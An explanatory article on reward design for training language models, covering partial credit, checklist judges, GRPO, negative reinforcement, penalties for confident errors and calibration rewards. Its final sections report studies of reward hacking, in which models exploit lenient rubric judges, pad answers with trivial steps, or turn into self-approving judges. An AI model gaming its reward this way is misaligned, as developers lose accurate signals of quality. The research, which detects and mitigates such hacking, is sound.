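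*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit for tasks that no program can fully check. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, a judge model answers them, and the reward is the share of items that pass. In one example, the answer has to be a list of three points that mentions Paris but avoids the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these three requirements gets a reward of 2/3. Training on checklist rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 percentage points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions.

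A graded reward also did well in *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to reason about the next word of a text. The reward is the probability that a second model assigns to the actual next word after reading only the reasoning, so reasoning that narrows the options earns some reward even if it doesn't settle on the right word. On ten general reasoning tests with each of two models, this method did better than one that rewards exact matches in 19 of 20 comparisons. But the two methods also required different kinds of reasoning, so the grading may not explain the whole difference.

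### A checklist as a judge

A checklist can also reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes, because errors on separate items partly cancel out. But it also rewards incomplete answers, which the designer may not want. Dash and colleagues work out when the benefit outweighs the drawback, taking a pass-or-fail reward without mistakes as the ideal.

Suppose a prompt has five requirements and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, whether it gives one verdict on the whole answer or a separate verdict on each requirement. The ideal reward is 1 for an answer that meets all five requirements and 0 for any other. The table shows the average squared difference between the reward given and the ideal reward, assuming the judge's errors on different requirements are independent.

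| Requirements met | Single verdict | Checklist average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The checklist is more accurate for complete answers and for very poor ones, but much less accurate for near misses. A longer checklist doesn't fix this. With a hundred requirements, an answer that met 80 of them would still earn about 0.68 on average, although the ideal reward is 0.

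This comparison makes partial credit look somewhat worse than it is. Methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which removes any excess that all the answers share. The comparison also counts every reward for an incomplete answer as an error, even when that reward helps the model improve. But a judge that misreads a prompt may get several items wrong for the same reason, in which case averaging helps less.

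### How middling answers crowd out the best one

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, identify a problem with partial credit that would arise even with a perfect judge. In their simplest setting, the model has a score for each possible output, and outputs with higher scores are more likely. During training, each score grows at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

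An output that the model rarely produces therefore gains probability slowly, however good it is. In one of their simulations, the best output earns a reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and a bad one −1. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 for these outputs, the average reward is −0.44.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Reward minus average | Growth of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
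| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.014 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.386 |

The middling output's score grows about 26 times faster than the best one's. As the model produces the middling output more often, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best output's advantage over that average shrinks toward 0.2. According to the equations, the best output's probability drops to about 0.04 percent before it recovers.

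If the middling output also receives −1, the average reward starts at −0.98, and only the best output receives more than that. The model then comes to prefer the best output several hundred times sooner than with the original rewards. Shang and colleagues call this kind of incorrect reward beneficial because it makes training faster.

They prove that the delay can be as long as you like. For any length of time T, if the best output starts with a low enough probability, training on the accurate rewards takes at least T longer to come close to the best possible average reward than training that gives the middling output the lowest reward. Most results on reward shaping, such as Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential-based bonuses, concern which behaviour is best. Here the best output is the same under both sets of rewards, and only the time needed to learn it differs.

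The theorem covers a model that answers a single prompt, knows the exact average effect of each change and makes very small adjustments. It also assumes that the outputs have nothing in common, so making one more likely has no direct effect on another. Real answers often overlap. A program that passes nine of ten tests may be one line short of passing them all, so learning to write it should help the model learn to write the correct one. Shang and colleagues find that the middling output need not delay learning the best one when the two are similar, but that it causes an even longer delay, perhaps a permanent one, when training towards one pushes the model away from the other.

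The same reasoning suggests that the value of a reward depends on the model that receives it. Shang and colleagues trained several language models with 13 reward models, programs that learn to predict which answers people prefer, and used a separate reward model as the standard of quality. One of the 13 ranked about 83 percent of answer pairs correctly by that standard. Training with it improved a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by 0.22 points but made one with 1 billion parameters worse by 1.95. Shang and colleagues also devised an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

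### A test with two constraints

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit directly by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting rules at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model was about equally likely to follow each rule at the start, both partial credit and all-or-nothing reward tended to work. When one rule was noticeably easier, the model that got partial credit could learn that rule and never learn the other, while the model with all-or-nothing reward could learn both. The same patterns appeared with two other small models.

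The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, though. In the setting where it did better, the model learned both rules in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on whether the model produced enough answers that followed both rules early in training. Each training step used 16 prompts with 96 answers each, or 1,536 answers. If one answer in 10,000 follows both rules, only about one step in seven includes such an answer.

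In such a case, an all-or-nothing reward gives the developer an even chance of full success, while partial credit may reliably produce half of what the developer wants. If the developer can afford to run training twice, the all-or-nothing reward will fully succeed at least once about 75 percent of the time.

For some pairs of rules with very different starting chances, partial credit taught both quickly, while all-or-nothing reward failed because there were almost no complete answers at the start. Shang and colleagues report the pairs of rules that showed typical patterns, so the results don't establish how often each reward is better. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who started with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. When complete answers were extremely rare at first, this worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

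### Would a smaller partial credit help?

A designer might try to get the benefits of both partial credit and all-or-nothing reward by giving partly correct answers only 0.1. With GRPO, the effect depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose seven out of eight answers get 0. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.65 whether it earns 0.1, 0.5 or the full 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

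The size of the credit starts to matter once a complete answer appears. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one earns 1, three are partly correct and four earn nothing. If the partial credit is 0.5, the group average is about 0.31, so the partly correct answers are above average and become more likely. If the credit is 0.1, the average is about 0.16, so the partly correct answers are below average and become less likely.

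A small partial credit therefore guides the model at full strength in groups with no complete answer, and discourages partly correct answers in groups that have one. This resembles Sun and colleagues' switch, but it happens separately for each group. If complete answers are so rare that most groups contain none, the model may settle on the easier of two rules before the credit begins to discourage answers that follow only that rule.

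### Which part of the answer was right?

Even a graded reward usually applies to the answer as a whole. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks at a product and predicts its weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. If the first two predictions are poor and the third is right, the total reward may be below average, in which case training discourages the correct prediction too.

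One method scores each prediction separately and passes the score back to the sentences of reasoning that seem to have led to it. It identifies these sentences by how strongly the model attended to them when it wrote the prediction. On a set of 7,200 products, adding the method to GRPO reduced the error by 5.74 percentage points for weight and 2.80 for dimensions, and improved the foldability measure by 1.76 points. Attention is only a rough guide to which reasoning the model relied on, but the method needs no human labels for individual sentences.

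### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, asked what happens if correct answers get no reward. They trained two models on 7,500 maths problems. One version of the training used only correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and another used only wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent however many attempts it gets. A model with a 20 percent chance on every problem scores 20 percent with one attempt but nearly 100 percent with 256.

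When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned only from mistakes, it improved however many attempts it was given, and it often matched or beat models trained with standard methods. When it learned only from correct answers, its first attempts improved, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than before training. The other model, Qwen3-4B, reached 94.0 percent on the first attempt when it learned only from mistakes, compared with 93.9 percent under GRPO. It did not improve when it learned only from correct answers.

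This happens because an update also affects answers the model didn't give. Suppose the model can take three routes from some point in a solution. Routes A and B lead to the right result, and route C is a mistake. The table shows how one update changes each route's score, up to a common factor.

| Route | Probability | After a reward for A | After a penalty for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | +0.25 | +0.10 |
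| B (correct) | 30% | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| C (wrong) | 20% | −0.10 | −0.16 |

When a model can take two correct routes, A and B, or make a mistake, C, rewarding A lowers B's score even more than C's. Penalising C raises the scores of both A and B, in proportion to how much the model already favoured each.

This works only if the model already has good alternatives. If its other options are also wrong, a penalty just moves it from one mistake towards another. So Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining what the model knows rather than teaching it new behaviour. Their evidence comes from fairly small models and from maths problems, where a program can check the final result.

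Plyusov and colleagues studied how correct but unusual solutions disappear under pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and one answer in twenty uses an unusual correct method. The chance that the model learns from a group of answers that doesn't include the unusual method is 45 percent with groups of two, 66 percent with groups of eight and 19 percent with groups of 32. The model often learns nothing from very small groups, and large ones usually include the unusual method, so groups of a practical size can be the worst for preserving it.

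Their remedy is to reduce the effect of groups in which most answers are already correct. In one model trained with groups of eight, this raised the average pass@256 on maths tests from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. Pass-or-fail rewards, too, can therefore make a model lose good answers, although in this case it replaces them with other correct ones.

### How much should a wrong answer cost?

If an answer can only be right or wrong, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer makes no difference under GRPO. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1, or 1 and −100, because the method subtracts the average reward and rescales the result. The size of the penalty matters once the model can also say that it doesn't know.

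*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead models to make errors even if the training text contained none. In one of its examples, three popular models were asked for the title of a computer scientist's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. A pass-or-fail reward does not discourage such guesses. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it earns slightly more than the 0 it would get for admitting ignorance.

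To change this, let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost k. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × k

on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make the model answer only when it is more than t confident, the designer sets k / (1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t).

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
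|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The calculation is the same as for the car that drives only when the risk of a crash is low enough, with "I don't know" in place of staying parked, and it has the same weakness early in training. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one, answering scores −2.2 on average, so the model learns to say "I don't know" to everything and stops attempting answers it could learn from.

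The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how the user will use it. Someone looking for ideas may welcome a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not. A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one confidence threshold for answering, unless the prompt specifies which penalty applies.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The designer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the model how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. This score, which Brier introduced in 1950, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and what happened. In its simplest form, with c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

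c − (q − c)².

Suppose a model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. A stated confidence of 60 percent scores 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A stated confidence of 100 percent averages 0.20, and one of 50 percent averages 0.35. For any chance p of being right, the average score is highest when the stated confidence equals p, and that average is p².

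Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both parts, that strategy earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average if the stated confidence is accurate. Since p² rises with p, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right.

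In experiments on a range of question sets, this reward made stated confidence much more accurate and largely preserved the share of correct answers. It also worked better than training a separate program to estimate confidence afterwards. Ordinary pass-or-fail training made confidence less accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

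Unlike partial credit for incomplete answers, right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward the model for settling on a mediocre answer. But each answer gives only one result, so it takes many answers to tell a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one.

### How models exploit a graded reward

A reward for each correct step of reasoning has the same weakness as a plain bonus for each step towards the charger. If every correct step earns 0.1, a model can double its reward by splitting five steps into ten, without improving the solution. Averaging over the steps removes that incentive, but the model can then raise the average by adding trivial steps that are certain to be correct.

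A model trained with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, can exploit the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge model checking each criterion. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies rechecked the answers on the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

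| Judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A high share of wrong credits can arise without exploitation, because the weak judge makes random mistakes and these make up more of the new credits as real improvements run out. But random mistakes wouldn't keep pushing the reward up, and the weak judge's scores continued to rise after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

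The most common mistake, about a third of more than 53,000 cases, was giving full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. Judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted text on the right general topic that didn't make the required point. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria into separate items would prevent the most common mistake, but not the others.

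Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, with fewer resources, when training has stopped helping. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. A developer who watched only the judge's score would have kept training to the end.

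Judges can also fail because the model being trained changes them. Dash and colleagues tried using one model as both writer and judge, which removes the need for a second model. The model could then raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge instead of a better writer. Its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps, which fits a judge learning to approve almost everything. To prevent this, they kept training the judge on examples with known verdicts and added a penalty for approving too much.

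Exploitation is hard to study when nobody knows the judge's faults in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit one and compare how easily models discover different biases. Outside such experiments, researchers have to rely on better judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, but warns that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

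Better judging can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training had shifted the model toward what the rubric measured, much as paying teachers for test results shifts their teaching toward the test. Most of the criteria gave credit for including something, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to score, and few criteria deducted credit for false claims.
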